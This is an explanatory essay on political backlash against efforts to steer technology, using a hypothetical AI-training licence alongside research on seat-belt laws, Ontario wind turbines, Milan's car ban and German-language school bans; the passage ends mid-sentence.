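# Backlash against attempts to steer transformative technology, and what it means for AI governance

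## What counts as backlash, and in what other ways can a policy defeat itself?

In the study of politics, backlash is resistance that a policy provokes against itself. Governments, companies and campaigners often make steering attempts, which are deliberate efforts to change the speed, direction or control of a technology. For example, a legislature may ban a line of research, a ministry may subsidise one, or a protest movement may demand a halt. Backlash can make such an attempt fall short of its goal, or even leave its backers further from the goal than when they started. Steering attempts can also fail in other ways, which people often mistake for backlash.

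A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a country requires a licence for training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation, because legislators want every such training run to pass a safety test first. Before the law, firms there carried out 40 runs of that size a year. Three years later, the legislators have not achieved their aim and want to know why.

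### Two definitions and a test

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, who wrote a book on policy backlash, has defined it in two ways. In 2019 he said it occurs when people or organisations mobilise against a policy during or after its enactment, so that the policy's supporters lose power and the policy becomes less likely to take root and expand. By 2022 he required only that a change in policy, or an attempted change, produce resistance that people widely notice.

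Suppose AI firms run advertisements against the licensing bill, newspapers cover the dispute for a month, and the bill then passes by the expected margin and stays in force. This is backlash under the 2022 wording but not under the 2019 wording, because the bill's supporters lost nothing. Counting by the looser 2022 wording therefore gives a higher total, which includes some campaigns that failed, as this one did. But the looser wording also clearly covers a bill that dies in committee, which matters here because many attempts to steer technology never become law.

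In a review of Patashnik's 2023 book *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) asked whether such a broad concept of backlash describes anything beyond everyday politics, since political scientists already expect groups to fight policies that impose concentrated costs on them. She saw little gain in applying the word to patients angry about the cost of their health plans or interest groups defending their resources, and suggested keeping it for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Her clearest example is the North Carolina campaign against anti-discrimination protections for transgender people, where the opponents stood to lose no money or benefits and were reacting to what they saw as a loss of status.

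Her restriction would exclude a chip maker that fights the licence to protect its sales. For somebody deciding whether to propose the licence, that is a bad omission, since the chip maker may be quite capable of killing it. But she has a point that "backlash" is an empty word if it covers every quarrel over money. What it can add is a causal claim, and a usable test has to include one. An episode counts as backlash if four conditions hold:

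1. **Attempt.** Somebody deliberately tried to change the speed, direction or control of a technology.
2. **Resistance.** People or organisations then acted against the attempt, for instance by lobbying, suing, protesting or voting.
3. **Cause.** The attempt produced the resistance, or produced more of it than there would otherwise have been.
4. **Setback.** The resistance moved the attempt's aim further away or weakened the people behind it.

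The setback condition needs a baseline. Lobbyists might strip the licence of half its force and still leave the country with more safety testing than if nobody had proposed a licence. That would be a real backlash, but the attempt would still have done some good. In a worse case, the country could end up with less testing than it would have had without the attempt. People arguing against a policy often mistakenly treat evidence for the milder outcome as evidence for the worse one.

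### Opposition that was already there

The causal condition is the hard one to apply. Suppose 35 per cent of voters disliked AI regulation before anyone proposed the licence, and the same 35 per cent dislike it afterwards, but now they write to their representatives. The licence has given them something to act on without changing their opinion, so only the extra activity can count as backlash. The same reasoning applies to spending. If AI firms spent $10 million a year fighting AI rules in general and now spend the same $10 million fighting the licence, it has provoked no new spending. If they now spend $40 million, at most $30 million is a response to the licence, and some of that might have come anyway as the industry grew.

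American seat-belt laws are a real case of the same kind. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) cites a 1984 Gallup poll in which nearly two-thirds of the public opposed mandatory seat-belt laws. States had barely begun to introduce these laws, so the laws can't have caused most of the opposition. They spread anyway. By 1995, 49 states had some such law, and belt use had risen from 19 per cent in 1985 to roughly 68 per cent. The opposition therefore fails the test for backlash, because it didn't set the policy back and the laws probably didn't cause it.

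The reaction to the ignition interlock in the 1970s counts as backlash. A federal rule meant to get people to wear seat belts led carmakers to fit new cars with a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 their opposition led Congress to bar the regulator from requiring it.

### Who resists, and whether they are right to

In an elite-led backlash, firms, parties or organised groups resist a policy, for example if three AI companies sue over a licence but public opinion doesn't change. A mass backlash is a measurable shift in public opinion or votes against a policy, caused by the policy itself, for example if voters who favoured licensing turn against it after losing access to a product they like. Counter-mobilisation is the organised part of either kind, meaning the money, lobbying, litigation, protest or votes that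 opponents gather.

Patashnik concludes from his case studies that backlashes are rarely wholly spontaneous or wholly contrived. The distinction still matters because opponents of a policy like to present a paid campaign as a popular revolt, and its supporters like to dismiss real public anger as paid for. Only evidence about public opinion before and after the backlash can settle which it was.

A policy can also wear away its own political support slowly, without any single fight, which political scientists call self-undermining feedback. For example, start-ups that welcomed the licence as a mark of quality might tire of the fees and waiting times, until five years later nobody is left to defend it.

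Calling something a backlash describes what caused it and what it did, and leaves open whether it was justified. The public protests against the Trump administration's separation of migrant families at the border were a backlash, and so was the white supremacist violence that followed Reconstruction and drove black voters from the polls in the American South. A backlash can punish politicians for ignoring what most people want, or it can strip people of their rights. The licence might be a bad law, written to protect the largest AI firms from competition, in which case its defeat would be democracy working as it should.

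### Failure without opponents

Policies can also go wrong when nobody opposes them. Robert K. Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* is the classic sociological account of why actions have effects that the people taking them did not foresee. One reason is ignorance. Another is error, such as assuming that whatever worked last time will work again, as when the drafters of the AI licence copy the rules for medicines. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so badly that they ignore its later effects. Basic values can also be a reason, because people who act on principle may not consider the consequences at all.

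Merton's remaining reason is the self-defeating prediction, in which a public forecast itself changes the situation. He gives the example of Marx, whose prediction that workers would grow more miserable helped spur them to organise, which then slowed the process Marx had predicted. In the licence example, announcing that the law takes effect in January could set off a rush of unlicensed training runs in December.

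Merton warned against equating unforeseen effects with undesirable ones. The economist Albert Hirschman later showed that "this reform will backfire" is a stock argument against reforms of every kind, so each such claim needs its own evidence. Three of these effects matter most for technology.

**Displacement** occurs when the restricted activity moves to a place, firm or method that the rule does not reach. Suppose licensed runs settle at 25 a year, against the earlier 40. Of the missing 15, firms have moved nine abroad, replaced three with runs just below the threshold, and given up three. Twelve of the 15, or 80 per cent, have therefore moved out of the law's reach. A legislator who looked only at domestic figures would see every large run passing its test and conclude that the law was a complete success.

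**Compensating behaviour** is harder to spot, because people obey the rule but change something else. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of the safety features that American regulators had begun to require in cars. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises the claim it disputes as being that extra deaths among people outside the car offset the gain to those inside. The reasoning is that a safer car makes speeding less dangerous for drivers, so they drive faster and put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. In a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman more cautiously called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

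Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set the mechanism out in equations. Let β₁ be the airbag's direct effect on the chance of an injury at a given speed, β₂ the effect of speed on that chance, and β₃ the effect of having an airbag on speed. The net effect is then

β₁ + β₂β₃.

The direct effect is negative: engineering estimates from the regulator held that early airbags would cut the probability of injury by 20 per cent. The product β₂β₃ is positive if drivers speed up. If it comes to 5 points, the airbag still delivers a 15-point cut, and if it comes to 20, the drivers have used up the whole benefit. Theory can't say which, and the studies disagree:

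- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, which the engineering benefits appeared to swamp.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or none.
- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an effect large enough to matter, though imprecisely estimated.
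- Winston and colleagues used records for 1,307 drivers in Washington State, 271 of whom switched to a car with an airbag. They found no statistically significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

That last result is the best support for a complete offset, but it is weaker than it looks. The original sample had only 16 accidents with evident injury or worse, so a null result on injuries could mean either a complete offset or a moderate benefit that the sample was too small to detect.

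Seat-belt laws offer better evidence, since states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the regulator had estimated, and found no significant support for compensating behaviour. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Peltzman's theory predicts more deaths among people outside the car. Most of the paper's estimates showed no change in those deaths, but a few showed a rise, chiefly those that weighted states by population.

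The argument over seat belts is unresolved. Maheshri and Winston point out that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent in estimates from crash tests and crash records, but by roughly 10 per cent in studies of whole populations. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore how belted drivers behave and who chooses to wear one, since crash records leave out drivers who never crashed. They grant that the studies measure different things, which may explain part of the gap, because a law affects only drivers who would otherwise have gone unbelted. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the regulator NHTSA, counts more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019. The same objection applies to that count to the extent that it relies on crash data.

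The effect may be clearest in racing. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race rose. So people probably do take more risks when they are better protected, but the size of the effect varies with the setting, and for seat-belt laws it did not come close to cancelling the benefit. Peltzman said in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the debate is still about the size of the effect, and that it was "ridiculous" to think he opposed seat belts.

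In the licensing case, compensating behaviour might mean that a firm cuts its in-house testing team after its model passes the official test, or that a hospital stops double-checking a model because it is licensed. An evaluator who examined only licensed models would repeat the crash-record mistake, because the most careful developers might well apply first, and their models would look safe whatever effect licensing had.

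**Pent-up capacity** is released when a restriction ends. If the licensing office froze all approvals for two years while firms kept buying chips and doubled their computing power each year, the first training run after the freeze could be four times the size of the last one before it. Safety researchers would have had no models of intermediate size to learn from. The lasting effect of the freeze depends on where the technology lands relative to its old trend. If it returns to the trend, the delay was only temporary. If it lands below, part of the delay has lasted, and if it lands above, the freeze has sped up the technology it was meant to slow. Pent-up capacity is one of the main points of dispute over proposals to pause AI development.

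### Telling the effects apart

All of these effects could produce the same disappointing headline three years after the law. They leave different traces.

| Effect of the licence | What would point to it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite-led backlash | Lobbying and lawsuits against the licence jump after its announcement, while polls stay flat | The same firms spent as much fighting AI rules the year before |
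| Mass backlash | Support for licensing drops, or its sponsors lose votes, most where the law is most felt | Support drops just as far in a similar country with no licence |
| Displacement | Large runs turn up abroad, or cluster just under the threshold | The worldwide total falls by as much as the domestic one |
| Compensating behaviour | Licensed firms cut their own testing, or users trust licensed models with riskier work | Testing and use stay as they were |
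| Pent-up capacity | Chips pile up during a freeze, and model size leaps when it ends | Growth resumes from the lower level at its old pace |

Several of these problems can happen at once, and one can contribute to another. A firm that can move its training runs abroad can also use the threat of moving them in lobbying, well before it moves any. But the problems need different remedies. Concessions might placate the firms suing over the licence, but they would do nothing about a licensed firm that has quietly stopped testing its own models.

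## Why do attempts to steer a technology provoke organised opposition?

Financial loss explains only part of organised opposition. It gives AI firms an obvious reason to sue over the licence, but many people lose money to public policy without suing or protesting, and some of a policy's fiercest opponents lose nothing by it. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have proposed several causes of organised opposition. Each works only under certain conditions, and a real dispute usually involves more than one.

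### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise far more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a rule on AI costs five firms $400 million each and benefits 100 million people by $40 each. The public gains $4 billion in total, twice what the firms lose, but each firm has ten million times as much at stake as each person who benefits.

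Somebody who cares only about their own money will act if

Δp × S > C,

where S is what they stand to gain or lose, C is the cost of acting, and Δp is how far the act changes the chance that the rule survives. Here are some invented figures:

| | One firm | One beneficiary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake (S) | $400 million | $40 |
| Action and its cost (C) | Lobbying campaign, $10 million | Letter to a legislator, $20 of time |
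| Change in the rule's chances (Δp) | 5 percentage points | 1 in a million |
| Expected return (Δp × S) | $20 million | $0.00004 |

The firm expects to get back twice what it spends. The letter would be worth writing only if it changed the rule's chances by 50 percentage points, which no letter does.

The firms also find it easier to share costs. If the campaign shifts the rule's chances by only 2 points, it is worth $8 million to each firm, so none would pay the full $10 million alone. If all five split the cost through a trade association, each pays $2 million, and the group is small enough for everyone to see who hasn't paid. The 100 million beneficiaries could raise the same $10 million by giving ten cents each. But nobody would notice one missing contribution, so each does best by leaving it to the others, and the group doesn't raise the money. Olson thought that large groups overcome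 this problem mainly by offering members something that outsiders can't have, such as insurance or a professional journal.

This is the ordinary interest-group politics that SoRelle wanted to distinguish from backlash. It can still pass the causal test, because the five firms had $400 million to protect only after somebody proposed the rule.

Olson's prediction fails if firms can pass the law's cost on to others. If each firm can recover $380 million of its $400 million cost by raising prices, its stake drops to $20 million, and the $10 million campaign returns only $1 million. A large firm may even welcome the rule if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The public side can also be stronger than the arithmetic implies. People give time and money to environmental groups whose success would never repay them, because they think the cause is right, and a politician looking for an issue can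 take up the interests of people who would never have organised themselves.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to promote a technology with subsidies. If a government gives the five firms $400 million each and 100 million taxpayers pay $20 each, the firms will lobby for the scheme and hardly any taxpayer will object. By Olson's logic, opposition is more likely to come from small groups whose members each stand to lose a lot, such as the residents of a town next to a new power station.

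### Losses that appear after the law has passed

Olson's five firms know what the rule will cost them. With a new technology, often nobody knows when the law passes.

Research on how policies reshape politics long concentrated on policies that build their own support. For example, Social Security, the American public pension, created a large group of pensioners with a strong interest in defending it. Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that policies can take many other courses. Some never take hold, and others lose support over time. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy can erode its own support, a process called self-undermining feedback.

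In one, a policy unexpectedly hurts a group that is already mobilised. Suppose only a dozen firms exceed the AI licence's threshold in the first year. Computing gets cheaper, and by the fifth year 300 organisations exceed it, including carmakers and university laboratories. They stayed out of the original debate because they didn't expect the law to cover them, but they already have trade associations and lobbyists, so they can start opposing it within weeks. This doesn't happen if the group sees the loss coming, because it will then bargain for an exemption before the law passes. It also doesn't happen if the people who lose have no organisation, or can't tell that the law hurt them.

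Politicians can also stir up opposition among voters. People generally feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, often about twice as keenly in experiments. A policy that gives voters gains worth 30 and losses worth 20 makes them better off by 10, but if they count each loss double, it feels like a loss of 10. A politician who wants to unseat the policy's sponsors can therefore campaign on the losses without mentioning the gains. The licence would be an easy target, since people notice when a product arrives a year late but can't see the accidents that testing prevented. This depends on some politician having a reason to campaign this way, which is less likely if every party voted for the law.

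Loss aversion can also protect a policy, because people see the removal of benefits they already have as a loss. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, survived a ten-year fight, including a failed repeal attempt in 2017. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* tracked a panel of Americans' responses to the law and found that policy and politics had competing effects. It theorises that people respond to a law's burdens as well as its benefits, and that party loyalty and trust in government can offset the effect of either.

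In the remaining route, a new alternative appears. Suppose 60 out of 100 legislators support the licence, 20 of them only because the alternative was no safety rule at all. Insurers then offer to cover AI accidents and set their own safety conditions. If those 20 prefer insurance, the licence loses its majority, although nobody likes it any less than before. A new option has no such effect if it appeals only to people who already opposed the law. It may also come too late, after firms have spent so much on complying that they would rather keep the existing rule.

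### Movements that look like winning

Jacobs and Weaver's routes require a policy that is already in force, but campaigns often meet organised opposition before they have changed any law. Sociologists call the opposing side a countermovement. Vidomus (2011) recounts in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* that sociologists took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, as opposition to the reform movements of the preceding years intensified.

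In 1996 David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out three conditions that make a countermovement likely:

1. The original movement shows signs of success.
2. Its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population.
3. Political allies are available to help the opponents mobilise.

Campaigners can be surprised by opposition that organises only once they seem likely to succeed. A group demanding a halt to AI development can hold marches for years without attracting an organised enemy, because nobody with much to lose expects it to win. If a bill to halt development then passes one chamber of a legislature, its opponents have a reason to spend money. Campaigners can therefore infer very little from a lack of early opposition about how much they will face later.

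Success can also be so complete that opponents see nothing left to fight for. Opposition is most likely when a movement has won something important but its opponents still have a way to reverse it. One example is the American abortion conflict, which Staggenborg examines in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. Opponents of abortion had organised in several states before 1973, when the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to it. After the ruling, they could still work through state legislatures and judicial appointments, and they built a national movement that did so until the Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

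Even a badly threatened group may achieve nothing without allies. In the licence example, AI firms might find allies among legislators whose districts depend on data centres, or in a ministry that wants the country to lead in AI. If every party and agency supports the licence, opponents have much less reason to organise.

Somebody also has to point out the threat. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) uses results from US Senate elections to argue that protest signals that a movement's side could win an election, and that opposing voters turn out when countermovement organisations present that prospect as a danger to them. If this is right, a backlash led by elites can set off a backlash among the wider public.

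### Freedom, status and party

Some people resist a rule even when it does them no harm. The psychologist Jack Brehm offered an explanation in 1966 with his theory of reactance. According to the theory, people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to restore that freedom when somebody threatens it. They may want the forbidden thing more, defy the rule, or turn against whoever imposed it. The urge is stronger when they value the freedom more and when the threat is more severe.

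In the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues studied opinions of laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Miami had banned these detergents and Tampa had not. Women in Miami rated them as more effective than women in Tampa did. The detergents were the same in both cities, so the ban probably raised their reputation, although other differences between the two cities could explain the result.

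People feel reactance only if they believe they had the freedom in the first place. Very few people expected to train a large AI model, so requiring a licence for training takes away nothing they thought was theirs, whereas a rule that blocks a chatbot they use every day does take something away. Reactance also seems to weaken once a restriction is certain. In experiments Kristin Laurin and colleagues published in 2012, people resented a restriction that might not come into force, but tended to talk themselves into accepting one that definitely would. This fits Meyer and Staggenborg's point that an incomplete victory invites more opposition than a complete one. It may also help explain the revolt against the seat-belt interlock, since drivers had good reason to think Congress would scrap the device if they complained loudly enough.

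Loss of status is hard to separate from loss of money in practice, although SoRelle wanted to reserve the word "backlash" for reactions to loss of status. She gives the example of the US tax authority denying tax-exempt status to private religious schools, which threatened both the schools' finances and the standing of the people attached to them. Something similar could happen with AI if a law treated people who publish their models openly as a danger to the public. They might oppose the law because they found it insulting, even if they were willing to do the paperwork.

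Party loyalty can draw people into a fight over a policy even when they have no stake in it. Once voters associate a policy with one party, politicians in the other party can gain by attacking it, and their supporters tend to take the same side. Patashnik thinks this is a main reason backlash has become so common in the United States. Majorities are now so narrow that the losing side keeps fighting, because it can hope to reverse the result after the next election. He contrasts the Affordable Care Act with Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, which conservatives made no effort to repeal after it passed in 1965. He adds that the federal government now decides many questions it once left to states and towns, so places that used to settle a question differently have to fight over a single national answer.

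Parties don't always divide this way. If both helped write a law, neither gains much by attacking it, and politicians gain little by campaigning on a technical rule that few voters have heard of. A party may also be split internally, for example between members who want to protect children from chatbots and members who dislike all regulation.

### Distrust of whoever gains power

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that people also resist a group because it is gaining power, regardless of how it plans to use that power. He was writing about the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners who want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe.

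Ngo began by claiming that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power. It raises a lot of money and seeks influence in governments and companies. It tries to control how AI systems acquire their values, and it favours giving jobs and grants to people who share its worries. It also recruits students and tries to prevent the release of some research and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Ngo did not call its members selfish, and he accepted that some of this behaviour is necessary to get anything done. But he thought the community went further than most advocacy groups, because it judges actions by their results, feels great urgency and focuses on elites.

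He then claimed that the world has strong defences against such behaviour. Outsiders can't easily check a group's motives, and people who want power usually have a fine-sounding reason, so outsiders look at who would gain power and resist accordingly. As examples, he listed public criticism of developers who kept their models closed, suspicion of billionaire funders, journalism that hinted at a conspiracy, and AI ethics researchers asking whose values the systems would follow. He also cited the rise of an accelerationist movement that defends open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify.

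Finally, Ngo claimed that strategies based on gaining power will become more of a gamble. As AI becomes more important, control over it becomes more valuable, and influence gained early could grow much larger. But this will also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles, and the safety community could lose to them.

In the licence example, suppose the government staffs the licensing office with people from AI safety groups. A firm whose models would easily pass every test has little money at stake, so by Olson's logic it has little reason to fight. On Ngo's account it might fight anyway, because it doesn't want those people to have a veto over its work.

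Several readers replied that AI companies seek far more power than their critics do. One wrote that Ngo's own employer was trying to acquire drastically more power than any other company ever had, and that much of what he called power-seeking was just people trying to stop it. Ngo agreed that AI companies strongly seek power, and said this is a big reason the public is so hostile to them. He had left the companies out because everyone already took their power-seeking for granted. This hostility fits his explanation, since it is another case of people resisting the powerful. But the objection counts against any advice that safety advocates should give up influence, because the companies might gain what the advocates gave up.

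Readers also doubted that the defences are as general as Ngo claimed. One pointed out that the Gates Foundation is rich, influences how technology develops and sometimes lobbies governments, and that ordinary think tanks exist to gain influence. Another asked whether Ngo knew that the safety community sought more power than the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one. He replied that his claim was about "most" advocacy groups and that he had never said he was sure.

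The most important disagreement was over whether any effective policy could have avoided opposition. Environmental rules make polluters pay for damage that others used to bear, and one reader thought a backlash against them was largely inevitable. Another made the same point about effective accelerationism (e/acc), arguing that its followers want technology to advance as fast as possible and would clash with anyone who proposed to slow AI down, however politely.

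Ngo replied that disagreeing in principle is very different from organised opposition. Silicon Valley had disagreed with the Democrats for years before it organised against them. In his view, the safety community's attacks on open-source AI gave e/acc an enemy, which may have been the biggest reason it grew from scattered anonymous online accounts into a political force. He had seen e/acc supporters' flags daring the government to "come and take" their computer chips. He had also met libertarians who moved towards the accelerationists because they opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. When a reader asked for more evidence, he said he couldn't think of any that he could easily show, and that he relied largely on impressions from knowing people in both camps.

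That is weak evidence for a claim about causes. A better test would compare two rules that cost firms the same amount, one enforced by the movement's allies and the other by an established agency with no ties to the movement. If firms fought both equally hard, the cost, rather than distrust of power, would explain their resistance. Without such a comparison, Ngo has identified a plausible cause but can't say how much of the resistance it explains.

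### Motive without means

Many policies that hurt people meet no organised resistance. Patashnik argues that this is because a backlash needs both a motive and the means to act on it.

According to New Books Network's page *Eric M. Patashnik, "Countermobilization"*, policies give opponents a motive to organise when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Opponents also need money, organisation and political skill. SoRelle, drawing on the book, adds that they need an opportunity too. American politics offers many, because a group that fails in Congress can try the courts, a federal agency or a friendly state government.

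Patashnik's cases with no backlash include the bailout of the savings and loan associations (American mortgage lenders that failed in large numbers in the 1980s) and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. The bailout cost taxpayers about $124 billion, or roughly $500 for every person in the country. The government spread the cost over several years, partly by borrowing, and no group of taxpayers lost much more than any other, so Olson's theory would predict a muted response.

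Even people with a strong motive to oppose a policy can fail to organise. Imagine that a government subsidy for AI translation costs 20,000 freelance translators $10,000 a year each. Their combined loss is $200 million a year, and for many of them $10,000 is much of their income. But they work alone, in different cities and languages, and may have no union or lobbyist. An AI firm that stood to lose $40 million from a new rule would have less at stake than the translators combined, but it could have lawyers working on the problem the same day.

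Resources also affect how long a fight lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compared 26 American gun-control groups with 29 gun-rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. But the gun-rights side, which had more stable revenue and depended far less on moments of public attention, kept growing for longer.

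## How often does backlash happen, and how can it be measured?

Nobody knows what share of policies provoke a backlash, but researchers have carefully measured a few suspected cases, usually by comparing people a policy hurt with similar people it didn't affect. The best of these studies concern wind turbines, old diesel cars, the German language and same-sex marriage. Some found a strong reaction, and others found none where many people had expected one.

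### Wind turbines in Ontario

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, a Canadian province, passed a law to speed up the building of wind turbines. It guaranteed companies a good price for their electricity and took away local councils' power to block projects. In a 2010 poll, 90 per cent of respondents supported wind power in their own region. But more than 50 local groups campaigned against the turbines, and when the Liberals lost their majority by one seat in the 2011 election, newspapers blamed the turbines.

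Stokes (2015) tested that explanation in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* by comparing election results from 2003, 2007 and 2011 in 6,186 precincts of about 350 voters each. By 2011, 184 precincts had a proposed turbine and 52 had a working one. Comparisons like this can easily mislead, because governments often put unwanted facilities in poor areas that can't fight back. In Ontario, however, companies chose the sites, mostly where the wind was strongest. Wind has little to do with politics, so the precincts with turbines could be fairly compared with those without.

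The Liberal share of the vote fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in similar precincts without one. Where a turbine was already running, the extra loss was 8 to 10 points. Stokes could detect losses up to 3 kilometres from a turbine, but not at 4 or 5. Most of the loss came from people switching parties, rather than from campaigners bringing new voters to the polls.

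The federal Liberal Party, which shared the provincial party's name but had no say over the turbines, lost at most about 2 points near them. This makes it hard to argue that these areas were simply tiring of Liberals.

Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost only about 6,050 votes because of the turbines, which may not have changed the result in any district. The government froze its wind policy in 2012 anyway, probably in response to the local opposition. The case therefore meets all four conditions of the test for backlash, even though most people in Ontario still liked wind power.

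An ordinary opinion poll would have missed this backlash. The 184 precincts made up 3 per cent of Stokes's sample, which already left out big cities such as Toronto. If Liberal support fell by 5 points in those precincts and nowhere else, it fell by only 0.15 points across the whole sample.

Stokes could not measure how many votes the policy won from supporters who lived far from any turbine, so her figures don't show whether it lost the Liberals votes overall. She also couldn't tell how much of the anger was about the turbines themselves, because every community that got one had also lost the power to refuse it.

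### Banned cars in Milan

The people who lost out in Ontario lived close together, whereas those in Milan lived next door to people who lost nothing. In July 2018 Milan's centre-left mayor announced Area B, which would bar the most polluting cars from entering 72 per cent of the city during the day on weekdays. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition to it.

Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners who lived in the zone. They took advantage of an arbitrary line in the rules. European cars belong to numbered emission classes, and the ban covered diesel cars in class Euro 4 but not petrol cars in the same class, or any car in the newer class Euro 5. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the ban from the effect of being the sort of person who drives a diesel or an older car. Here is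 how the calculation works, with invented figures for the share of owners voting Lega:

| | Diesel | Petrol | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euro 4 | 36% (banned) | 23% | 13 points |
| Euro 5 | 25% | 24% | 1 point |

Among owners of Euro 5 cars, which the ban did not cover, diesel drivers were 1 percentage point more likely than petrol drivers to vote for Lega. Among owners of Euro 4 cars, the gap was 13 points. If the two gaps would have been the same without the ban, it raised Lega's vote share by 12 points among the drivers it affected.

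After adjusting for age, gender, education and income, owners of the banned diesels were on average 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, a large effect given that 24.4 per cent of the sample voted for the party. These owners reported a median loss of €3,750. They reacted before the ban applied to their cars, as the election was in May 2019 and the ban did not reach them until October.

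These drivers held much the same environmental views as other drivers, and they showed more interest in donating to a local group that campaigns against smog. But they were 36 points more likely to agree that protecting the environment is a job for governments and big firms more than for citizens, so they seem to have objected to who had to pay.

Owners who received money from the city to replace their cars were no more likely to switch to Lega than owners whom the ban had not affected. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that compensation prevents backlash. The January 2021 survey asked whether people had received compensation by then, so some may have got it after the election. Owners also had to apply for the money, and those who were less angry with the city may have been more willing to apply.

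Milan fits the definition of a mass backlash because the policy led people to vote against it, but it is less clear that anyone suffered a setback. The study found no loss for the mayor's Democratic Party, and about half the people who switched to Lega had previously voted for small parties. Other residents may have rewarded the mayor for cleaner air, but the study did not try to measure whether they did. It also relied on respondents' memory of how they had voted 20 months earlier.

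In *Green backlash and right-wing populism*, Bosetti, Colantone and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of how climate policies affect politics and also found backlash among citizens whom the policies had hurt, with the populist right benefiting. Their reference list includes a February 2024 correction to the Milan study, so readers who need that study's exact figures should check them against the correction.

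Parties don't always lose votes when their policies destroy jobs. Good Authority's *Is there a green policy backlash* describes research on Spain, where the Socialist Party gained votes in coal-mining towns after it agreed with the unions to close the mines, support the workers and invest in the area.

### German lessons after the First World War

Some backlash takes decades to appear and happens without anyone organising it. After the First World War, several American states tried to assimilate the children of German immigrants by banning German from their schools. Indiana and Ohio banned it from elementary schools in 1919, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky did not. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) used census records to trace 14,593 sons of German immigrants into adulthood. She compared men from both sides of the state borders, and men young enough to have been at school under the ban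 with those who had already left.

Among men with two German parents, those who had been at school under the ban were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American. They also gave their children names that were more distinctively German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert. According to army records, they were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and only 13 per cent of the younger men in the sample volunteered at all.

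Fouka attributes this reaction to parents working harder at home to pass on what schools had stopped teaching. In support, she found that it was stronger in counties with few Germans, where children could not pick up the culture from their friends. It was also stronger in counties with many Lutherans, whose church had run German-language schools.

The ban at first seemed to make men more likely to marry outside the group, and this result reversed only when Fouka adjusted for how many German partners were available. Men with only one German parent reacted weakly or even became more assimilated. The ban failed on average, with no clear effect on assimilation across all German-Americans, and it backfired among those most attached to the language.

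An average over a larger group can hide such a reaction. According to a news item from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, another study of English-only school laws looked at immigrant children of every background and found that the laws had very little impact on whether these children learned English, stayed in school or served in the army.

In a presentation, Fouka (2023) listed language policies that helped create a common culture, in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia, alongside others that had no effect or made things worse. Fouka doesn't claim that such policies usually backfire.

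### Same-sex marriage and the missing backlash

In 2015, as the US Supreme Court prepared to decide whether same-sex couples had a right to marry, commentators on both left and right warned it not to move too fast. Even Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the Court's most liberal justices, had publicly worried about a backlash.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, had already tested this fear. They defined an opinion backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. They gave each of 2,402 people recruited online one of four invented news stories. Two reported the legalisation of gay marriage in Oregon, one by a court and the other by the state legislature. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth was about gun control, to show what people thought when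 they had read nothing about gay rights.

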